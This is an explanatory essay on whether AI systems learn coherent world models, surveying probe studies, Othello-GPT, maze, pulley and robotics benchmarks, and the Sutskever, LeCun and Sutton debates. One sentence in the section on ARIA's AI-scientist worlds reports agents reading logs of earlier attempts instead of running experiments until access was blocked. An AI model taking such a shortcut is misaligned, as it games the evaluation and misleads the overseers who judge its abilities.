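A world model also affects how a system learns. Someone who knows the town's map and hears that one route ends at a bakery will assume that every other route to the same junction ends there too. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when many would fit the data. The test has little in common with the probes that read activations.

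For a world with a finite number of states, they give each state an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model on a few labelled sequences, record the labels it gives to new sequences, and repeat this with fresh random labels. If $\phi(x)$ is the state that sequence $x$ reaches and $\hat m_D$ is the model after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

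$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

The first score is high if the model gives the same label to sequences that reach the same state. The second is high if it gives different labels to sequences that reach different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted where planets would be, and Newton later found the law of force that explained the patterns. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict planets' positions had also learned the law of force. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and wrote the positions as sequences of coordinates. A transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its predictions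 accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in systems it had not seen.

Under Newton's laws, what happens next depends on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the value to predict was a simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. The copies often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

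Next they fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force directly. On our own solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points as training data, its force arrows were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

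where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search ran on five random samples of predictions, each drawn from many solar systems, and returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and another was $F\propto\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$. When a simple comparison method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

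This kind of search returns a formula even when the numbers don't follow one, so the five different formulas are better evidence that the network had no law of force than that it had five separate laws.

The comparison was also a little unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have worked out the masses from positions, whereas the comparison method was given them. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also tested a variant with two bodies of similar mass, and the search still failed to find Newton's law. The force arrows are the cleanest evidence, because the researchers rescaled the forces within each system so that only distance and direction mattered, and the network still got them wrong.

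*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to the design of the network. The 2025 experiment divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. When the paper added general assumptions, such as that space is smooth and that the next position depends on the recent past, a transformer learned a Newtonian model. The length of the context mattered too. A network given a long stretch of the orbit learned its overall geometry, as Kepler did, while one given only the last few positions learned to compute forces.

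So the original network may have had a coherent model of orbits that was different from the one the researchers were testing for. The result also shows that transformers can learn Newton's model, but they needed help from people who already knew what they hoped to find.

### Othello-GPT's local rules

The best evidence for a world model inside a network comes from Othello-GPT, where editing the board represented in its activations changes its moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, suggests that the network works out the board using many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board.

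One neuron, for example, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This guess is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct it. The neuron also doesn't apply the rule to equivalent squares elsewhere on the board, although a person who understood how discs get trapped would. Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and the researchers found neurons in three layers that detect about three-quarters of them very accurately. Some neurons track how far the game has gone, which helps because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves.

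*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) finds that many neurons follow compact logical rules and that intervening on them changes the network's behaviour predictably, though some of the network's computation is more diffuse.

A commenter under the 2024 report objected that any fast parallel algorithm would look like this internally. A person can update the board after each of up to 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it must do much of the work at once. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs many local checks, and if they all ran at once, an observer might take them for unrelated rules. On this view, the test of coherence is whether a short procedure could generate all the rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later forum post, describes rules that share a template: start from a square, follow a run of one player's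 discs in a given direction, and stop at a disc of the other colour. The rule for A4, which has no counterpart elsewhere, is evidence against a short procedure.

Local rules can also produce coherent behaviour. On Vafa and colleagues' 2024 test, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction. Whatever the network computes internally, its predictions hardly depend on the order of the moves that led to a board.

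The inductive bias probe gave a worse result. A transformer trained on Othello scored about the same as an untrained one for giving the same board the same label (0.70 versus 0.71), but lower for separating different boards (0.62 versus 0.84). Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to lump together boards with the same legal next moves. That makes sense, because next-token prediction does little to train a network to separate such boards.

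But the probe used only 100 labelled examples at a time. With far more data, the pretrained transformer learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. Pretraining had given it considerable information about the board that it could use for new tasks, even if it did not use that information by default.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

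Tests like these can only detect incoherence that shows up in a model's answers. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that two networks can behave identically and still differ greatly in how well their internal representations are organised.

Kumar and colleagues use the example of a skull image from Picbreeder, a project in which people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each image is the output of a tiny network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The image shows the network's output for every possible input, and each neuron inside the network can also be drawn as a picture. Kumar and colleagues trained another network to produce the same skull by the usual method, gradient descent. The evolved network's neurons showed orderly, reusable parts such as symmetries, while the trained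 network's neurons were disorganised.

Kumar and colleagues call this kind of disorganised representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, like a program with the same function copied into ten files. It is entangled if features that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the hair colour in a portrait also changes the leaves in the background. When they varied individual weights, the picture changed in much more meaningful ways in the better-organised networks.

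They suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that it is most harmful where training data is sparse, including at the edge of human knowledge. This is a conjecture, because their evidence comes from networks that each draw one image. The evolved skull also had an advantage, since nobody had set it as a target beforehand. A language model has to handle billions of different contexts, which may reward reuse in a way that copying one picture does not. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a term to the training objective to encourage tidier representations, modelled on the regular patterns in Picbreeder's networks.

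### Would bigger models or better training data help?

There is little evidence that large pretrained models do better than the taxi and orbit networks, which were small by current standards and trained from scratch. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave eight general-purpose models puzzles about which of three people sat in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could follow, and its compression score was 0.21. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

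In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path with ten of its 450 force values filled in, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the rest were poor. The results show that size and pretraining hadn't solved the problem by then, but not that they can't help, since all three models are now well behind the best. Yuan and Søgaard found representations of the Othello board in larger models, but did not test whether those models treated equivalent games alike.

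The case for more varied training data is much stronger. In the taxi experiment, the network trained on random walks was by far the most coherent. It also had more data and more parameters than the network trained on shortest paths. But the network trained on paths with traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had ten times as much data as the shortest-path network, and it scored no better than the latter. The Othello results show the same pattern. The network trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When Vafa and colleagues forced a different legal move 10% of the time, the random-game network still finished 97% of its games legally, compared with only 5% for the championship network. Good players and sensible drivers cover only a small part of the possible games and routes, so a network can imitate them without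 learning the rest.

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, tested this with equal amounts of data. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, a pretrained model with nine billion parameters, on plans for two standard puzzles, stacking blocks and delivering packages by plane. Some copies learned from the best available plans and others from random walks. Nearly all the plans the models produced were valid and reached the goal. At a random point in each plan, Emami and colleagues checked whether the model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. The models trained on random walks passed about 81% of the time, and those trained on the best available plans passed 9% of the time.

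Two further results make this harder to interpret. Linear probes could tell legal actions from illegal ones almost perfectly in all the models, including those whose output probabilities did not distinguish them. The probes were much worse at reading some facts about the state, such as which block was on which. Emami and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to test whether the models used any of this information.

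The models were also tested on puzzles larger than the three-to-five-block ones they had trained on. With six or more blocks, the random-walk model never reached the goal, though 72% of its six-block plans contained only legal moves. The model trained on optimal plans reached the goal in 59% of the six-block puzzles, and one trained on random walks that never returned to an earlier state did so in 53%. Evidently a model can learn which moves are legal without learning how to reach a goal. The random-walk model's training plans were also at most five steps long, which probably contributed to its failure.

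Another way to improve coherence is to change the training task. In multi-token prediction, a network learns to predict several tokens ahead as well as the next one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows why this might help. Multi-token prediction pulls together the activations for different histories that lead to the same future, as compression requires.

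Training a model to predict several steps ahead can also teach it moves that never occur in the data. The researchers trained a toy model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a move from A to D, which was not in the data. To discourage such shortcuts, they added a penalty that keeps the network's predicted activations close to the ones it computes when it reaches the predicted step. On the Manhattan shortest-path data, their best version raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of valid routes under 1% detours from 69% to 73%, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. The gains were small compared with the results from random walks.

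A last reply is that people's mental models are patchy too. Few New Yorkers could draw an accurate map of Manhattan, and many people who throw a ball well would describe the forces on it incorrectly. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it. Vafa and colleagues compared their networks with a perfect map, not with taxi drivers, so a low score doesn't show that a network is less coherent than a person. Still, a driver who misses a turn can usually find another route, which the network trained on shortest paths often failed to do.

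## Do the strongest models act as if they understood how things work?

The networks that learned Manhattan's streets and the planets' orbits were small, and each performed one task. With large general-purpose models, researchers more often study behaviour. They give a model problems whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised and count how many it gets right.

Such scores are hard to interpret. The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly without having learned the law of force, so a right answer doesn't show how a model arrived at it. A wrong answer can also have several causes. If a model controlling a robot drops a plate instead of putting it in the dishwasher, it may not know how a dishwasher works, or it may have misjudged where the rack was, or had too little practice with the robot's hand.

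### Pulleys drawn in code

A system of pulleys lets a person lift a weight with less force by pulling more rope. Its mechanical advantage is

$$\text{mechanical advantage}=\frac{\text{length of rope pulled}}{\text{height the weight rises}}$$

With a mechanical advantage of 2 and no friction, a person needs half the force required to lift the weight directly but pulls twice the length of rope. The number of pulleys does not reliably indicate the mechanical advantage. A pulley fixed to the ceiling only changes the direction of the pull, so the advantage is 1 with either one or two fixed pulleys. A single pulley that rises with the weight gives an advantage of 2.

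In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 to estimate the mechanical advantage of pulley systems. The models saw only the source code for drawing the diagrams. On 810 diagrams with true values from 1 to 5, they were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five values. The number of pulleys predicted their estimates better than any other feature of the diagrams, so the models seem to have counted pulleys. When Robertson and Wolff controlled for such features, the true mechanical advantage helped predict only GPT-4o's estimates.

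Robertson and Wolff then paired each working system with a useless one that had the same number of parts. When the parts of the useless system were scattered at random, the models picked the working system 80.7% of the time. When the useless system looked properly connected but its rope passed no force to the weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 50.8%, which is chance, so they couldn't tell which rope would move the weight.

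This is good evidence that the models used a heuristic, because their mistakes are the ones that counting pulleys would produce. It is weaker evidence about their knowledge of pulleys in general, because working out from coordinates whether a rope passes over a wheel is laborious in itself, and the study has no human results for comparison. The models are also long out of date, and none of them had the training in extended reasoning that leading models now receive.

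### The same maze in two notations

If the notation is part of the difficulty, the same problem should become easier in another one. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested this with mazes. Here is a very small maze as a grid of characters, where S is the start, E the end and # a wall:

```
S . #
# . #
# . E
```

The other notation lists each pair of connected squares by row and column, counting from zero: (0,0)–(0,1), (0,1)–(1,1), (1,1)–(2,1), (2,1)–(2,2). Most people would prefer the grid because they can see the route at a glance, but a language model receives the grid as one long line of tokens. To find that the middle square of the top row connects to the one below it, the model has to match positions in two separate rows, while the list gives that connection directly.

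Li, Zhu and colleagues generated 50 mazes of each size from five-by-five to nine-by-nine and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. When told to reason step by step, Gemini solved 86% of the five-by-five mazes when they were written as lists but only 34% when they were written as grids. Across the three smallest sizes, it solved 80% to 86% with lists and 16% to 34% with grids. A path had to match the stored solution exactly, even though the mazes contained loops and could have more than one route, but this rule applied to both notations.

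They conclude that the models lack a robust spatial world model, because a system that turned both notations into the same internal map would do about equally well with either. The results do show that the models' ability depends on the notation, but a model that fails with grids may still have some map-like ability, since it may fail to read the grid before it can plan a route.

In another of their experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost none of the five-by-five mazes presented as lists when prompted only for the path, but 78% when prompted to reason first. Its parameters were the same both times, so the model already had whatever knowledge produced the 78% when it scored close to zero.

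Li, Zhu and colleagues also asked the models four questions about distances in one maze, and the last question was the same as the first. The models mostly treated the repeated question as a new one. This is only weak evidence that they weren't building up a map of the maze, because someone with a map might also just look again.

### Predicting the result of an action

A more direct test of a world model is to describe a situation, name an action and ask what happens next. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with programs that simulate an environment entirely in text, such as a house where an agent can open drawers and move objects. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the program's response. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

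| Model | Household (ALFWorld) | Science lab (SciWorld) | Text adventure (TextWorld) | Online shop (WebShop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

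Three examples are very unlikely to have taught GPT-5 how a house works, but they could have shown it how the program words its messages. Any other wording counts as wrong under exact matching, so much of the failure in the first row is probably due to format.

Qwen2.5-7B is a far smaller model than GPT-5, but it had practised on 40,000 recorded sessions in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in the shop. Li, Wang and colleagues also checked whether its errors built up over many steps. They let an agent carry out a whole task inside the model's imitation of the environment, then replayed the same actions in the real one. The measure is

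$$\text{consistency ratio}=\frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate when acting in the real environment}}$$

As the agent, GPT-5 completed 91% of household tasks in the real environment. The actions it chose inside the imitation worked 86.7% of the time when replayed in the real one, a ratio of 0.95. Across seven agents, this ratio averaged 0.96 for the house, 0.91 for the laboratory, 0.92 for the text adventure and 0.67 for the shop.

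The shop is harder because no rule predicts which products a search will return, so a model would need information about the stock. In the house and the laboratory, by contrast, the fine-tuned model received a full description of the starting state, including what was behind closed doors.

A language model can thus learn a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense. But this model was trained on tens of thousands of examples of the exact task it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that ordinary pretraining produces a world model. We also can't tell from a score of 99.9% whether the model tracks the state of the house or has learned many local rules about what usually follows what. The predictions are useful either way. GPT-4o's results in the shop improved by 5.5% when it could check its actions against such a model before taking them.

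### Worlds with unfamiliar rules

Models have read a great deal about drawers and shops, so to test whether they can discover how something works, researchers need worlds whose rules appear in no book. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA describes five such worlds, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden laws that differ from those on Earth.

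ARIA's agent, Albert, had three to six simulated instruments in each world and up to 24 hours. After exploring, it ran in a loop. One part proposed several hypotheses with experiments to test them, another chose which to pursue, and a third ran the experiment. It stopped when it submitted a theory or ran out of time.

With GPT-5.5 as its language model, Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal law but only two of the chemical ones. It found no more than three laws in any other world with either model. Knowledge of real chemistry would have been misleading in the chemistry world, so recall doesn't easily explain the successes.

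The scoring was generous, though. ARIA ran each model three times per world, kept the best run and deducted no points for false laws. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a world in one run has a $1-0.6^3$, or 78%, chance of solving it at least once in three. ARIA keeps the laws secret so that they don't end up in training data, so outsiders can't judge how strange they are. In early runs, the agents sometimes read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, and ARIA blocked their access.

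The games in ARC-AGI-3 test a similar ability. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the test's maker, ARC Prize, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, which were the best on record at the time. The model got the lower score when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and the higher one when the surrounding program also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, the same change raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Someone who saw only the 17.5% might have concluded that the model can't work out the rules of a new game.

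GPT-6 Astra, run at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the typical person who finished the level. The human results come from tests with about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure because it thought a machine would need much more trial and error to learn the rules.

The model's notes give some evidence of how it plays. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", to record where the player is, what it carries and which way it faces. In a separate set-up with code execution, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare the first program's predictions with what happened. This is a world model, even though part of it is in text and code rather than in the model's activations.

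When a model can carry forward only its notes, its later moves have to depend on them, so the notes probably reflect part of how it played. The 99.9% score is a better measure of ability, but we can learn less from it about how the model played because the reasoning that raised the score is hidden. The games also have a definite goal to find, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

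### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks like counting coffee mugs in a picture, which seem easier than working out the rules of a new game. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes in names, layout or details. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores don't represent everyday use.

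They asked 18 models each question six times. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$, a model's consistent score for a family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

The consistent score is the chance that four answers drawn at random for each of four questions, 16 in all, are all correct. If a model answers each question six times and gets one of the 24 answers wrong, its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but its consistent score is $5/15$, or 33%.

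| Model | Single try | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this gap arises because small error rates compound. A model that is right 99% of the time, with random errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. But not all the errors are random, since about half of the shortfall, averaged over the models, comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

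Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because in nearly every family they get at least one of the 16 answers right. But a model using a crude shortcut could do that too. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions drew only 11 wrong answers in total. If the models lacked a concept, they should have done badly on all four questions, and if they were careless, different models should have failed different questions. The results fit a heuristic that doesn't cover that one question, but they also fit models misreading one picture.

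Misreading the image is the better explanation for most of the mistakes. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, and a second judge from another company put the share at 72%. Extra reasoning also helped little on visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistent score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Reasoning can't recover a detail that the model missed in the image. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models were also consistently weak on visual questions that people find easy.

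Vision doesn't explain all the wrong answers. In 8% of them, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. When a model gives the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition has changed, it looks much more like recall than reasoning about the situation described.

People also make mistakes. Individuals answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues had discarded questions that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody measured how consistently people answer the variants, so it isn't clear that the best models are less reliable than people.

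### Moving a robot's hands

Robotics tasks require perception, knowledge and motor skill, so it can be hard to tell why a model fails at them. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), no language model ever got a collapsed simulated humanoid to stand up. The best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it directed a robot arm's movements itself. Models did much better when they gave high-level commands to a separate network already trained to move the robot, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in motor control.

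When Berman and colleagues had models steer a four-legged robot while a trained controller handled the walking, the models still failed at tasks that need a stable memory of a space. In one such task, the robot followed coloured markers along a winding path, the markers vanished, and the model had to bring it back to the start. Failing at this suggests a missing world model more strongly than a fall does, though weak perception could also spoil the memory.

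Progress since July has been fast. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The tasks and controls differ from those in July, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports similar progress on other tests. In August, the best system could finish a quarter of the tasks reliably (at least four times in five). By November, the best system could do so for 43% of them, and language models ranked first and second, ahead of systems designed for robots.

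The models' successes and failures in Artificial Analysis' test don't match how intellectually difficult a person would find the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at adding a number on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart. All the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt at the laundry task ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Models that can solve the abacus task very likely know that laundry goes in the drum. Five practice runs are also very few for learning to handle cloth with three-fingered hands.

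The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that in another robot test, RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the instructions told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The article concludes that such models lack physical common sense. The model did need the hint, but a language model asked how to lift a pot would almost certainly mention the handles. More likely, the model had that knowledge and did not apply it when it chose a grip.

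## Can a system trained mostly on text learn how the world works?

A language model can explain how to lift a heavy pot by its handles, though it has learned about handles mostly from text. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about the world this way. Some expect that a network that predicts text well enough will learn about the world the text describes. Others reply that much of what people know is never written down, or that a network trained on writing learns about the writers rather than the world.

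### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a well-known case for learning from text in a public conversation in March 2023. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network must learn about the process behind the text to predict it well. His example is a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. To predict the name, a reader has to have understood the plot.

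Sutskever connects prediction with data compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits by giving shorter codes to the tokens that the model expects. The total is about

$$\text{bits}=-\sum_{t}\log_2 q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining minimises this same sum. Suppose the novel has eight suspects and each name is one token. A model that knows only that a suspect's name comes next gives each a probability of 1/8, which costs 3 bits. A model that has followed the clues and gives the culprit 90% pays only 0.15 bits, so training favours it.

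Part of this argument is mathematics. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities of the process that produced the text, the average cost is

$$H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the unpredictability that no model can remove. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A perfect predictor must therefore get the culprit right as often as the clues allow.

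The empirical premise is that real networks, trained on finite text, approach this ideal by modelling what the text is about. Following the plot of a detective novel saves fewer than three bits over perhaps 100,000 words, and a shortcut such as "the culprit is rarely the first suspect" might save some of those bits without following the plot. The evidence from small networks is mixed. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board, but a network trained on taxi routes gave nearly perfect directions without a coherent map.

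Even a perfect predictor would model the world only as far as the world affects what people write. Sutskever thinks this is further than one might expect. He says that networks trained without images still learned that red is more like orange than like blue, because visual information slowly leaks into text. A person hears about a billion words in a lifetime and so needs other sources, whereas a network can train on trillions. He describes an "exchange rate" between text and vision, in which more text makes up for a lack of images.

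### What people leave out of writing

In the 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that no amount of text would be enough. They wrote that language is good at describing separate objects and how they relate, but bad at describing irregular shapes, the motion of objects and the workings of a complex mechanism. Reading a musical score is different from hearing the music, and neither gives a person the skill to play it.

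Language also conveys little by itself, because speakers rely on what their listeners already know. To understand "the box was in the pen", a person has to know that a box could fit inside a playpen but not a writing pen. Writers leave out this kind of knowledge because every reader has it, and a network trained only on text has no other way to learn it. Browning and LeCun conclude that such a system would never come close to human intelligence, even if trained "until the heat death of the universe".

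They accept that language models have some genuine understanding, since predicting the answer to a word problem can require solving it. But they compare this understanding to that of a student who has picked up the jargon of a subject without knowing what the subject is about.

Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that the models of the time could explain long division but not do it, and had a memory of roughly a paragraph. Today's models still learn much of what they know from text, yet they prove theorems and work on tasks that would take a skilled person days, so those failures were evidently not permanent limits. The claim about shapes and movement has held up better, because many of the leading models' mistakes on easy questions come from misreading images.

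Low bandwidth is also a weaker objection than it sounds, because a slow channel can carry a lot of information over time. The word "never" would be justified only if some essential knowledge were missing from text altogether, and text includes tables of measurements, instrument logs and engineering designs stored as code, as well as conversation. The case that something essential is missing is strongest for skills that hardly anyone records in any form, such as how hard to grip a wet plate.

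A related argument, the grounding objection, applies however much text a system is trained on. Words refer to things outside language, and a system with only words can connect them only to other words, like someone trying to learn Hungarian from a dictionary written entirely in Hungarian. A text-only model can learn that red is close to orange, for example, but it can't recognise a red object, because nothing links the word to light. But if the model has already learned accurately how colours relate to one another, a camera and a few labelled examples might be enough to provide that link. Even without it, a model can correctly answer many questions about colour, including what happens when someone mixes two paints.

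### What a person would say and what will happen

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that language models learn to predict the wrong thing. In a September 2025 interview (*Richard Sutton*), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a system would have to build a world model to imitate all the text on the internet. Sutton disagreed, saying that language models only mimic people, who do have models of the world. He said the models can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen".

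When people are wrong about the world, predicting what they will write differs from predicting what will happen. If everyone who had written about a frozen lake wrongly believed that the ice would hold, an ideal predictor of text would produce the same error, while someone who stepped onto the lake would discover it. For Sutton, knowledge consists of predictions about what will follow an action, and a learner corrects them by acting and seeing what happens. He says that a language model in use makes no such predictions, isn't surprised by events and doesn't change because of them.

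Patel replied that a model working on a mathematics problem often notices that its approach has failed and tries another. Later evidence supports Patel's point, since GPT-6 Astra checked its predictions against what happened in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Sutton's criticism applies more to the choice of training data than to next-token prediction itself. The small Qwen model learned to imitate a simulated household by predicting tokens, but those tokens recorded what the simulator did, not what a person would say. Ordinary training text contains similar records, such as laboratory results and the output of computer programs.

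His argument about lasting learning is stronger. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it loses whatever it works out during a task when the task ends, unless it saves notes. Continually updating the parameters would avoid this, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. Sutton considers the problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

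Patel also asked why pretraining couldn't be a good starting point for learning from experience, since a pretrained model can get some answers right and further training can reinforce them. Sutton answered that prior knowledge has to be about some truth, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say. That describes pretraining fairly, but a reward that depends on whether a program works provides a standard for testing the model's guesses, and it doesn't matter that those guesses came from imitating people.

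Sutton says mathematics is a special case because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. If he is right, even impressive proofs are weak evidence that a model has learned how physical things behave.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, to build a different kind of system. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He is also still a professor at New York University (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026).

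His proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame. If a car drives past a tree, the generator must guess how each leaf will move, although the leaves are unpredictable and have no effect on the car. A JEPA avoids this by predicting a summary of the next frame. An encoder $f$ turns the present observation $x$ and the later observation $y$ into lists of numbers, and a predictor $g$ tries to get from one list to the other, given an action $a$:

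$$\text{loss}=\big\|\,g(f(x),a)-f(y)\,\big\|^2$$

Training also shapes the encoder, so the encoder can learn to leave out the leaves and keep the car. Versions for still images work the same way but without an action. They predict a summary of the hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts.

However, the encoder could leave out everything by giving the same list of numbers for every image. The predictor would then always be right and the loss would be zero. Researchers call this collapse. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) describes how earlier JEPAs prevented it with various engineering tricks, which the more recent LeJEPA replaces with a rule about how the lists must be distributed.

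*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) uses a rule of this kind, which spreads the lists out evenly in every direction. LeWAM also learns to propose actions. To plan, it samples several, predicts the outcome of each in the space of summaries and compares them. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on tasks with many steps, compared with 10.9%. It also planned 32.3 times faster.

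These are large improvements over earlier JEPAs, but they don't show that language models can't learn the same things. More than half of the long tasks still failed. Tech Times describes May 2026 research by LeCun's associates that supported the choice of what to predict but found current models brittle.

The argument about leaves doesn't count against language models either. Litman points out that language is already a compressed description, so predicting tokens doesn't waste effort on irrelevant detail in the way that predicting pixels does. LeCun's objection to text, which is close to Sutton's, is that predicting the next token requires a model of how people communicate, not of physical reality.

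*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) disputes the division between language models and world models. It defines a world model by its states, its actions and a rule for how actions change states. In a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of a token, and the rule is to add that token to the end of the text. By this definition every language model is a world model, but a trivial one, because the rule for adding a token would be the same in a world without gravity. Dubois acknowledges that everything of substance is in how the model chooses its tokens.

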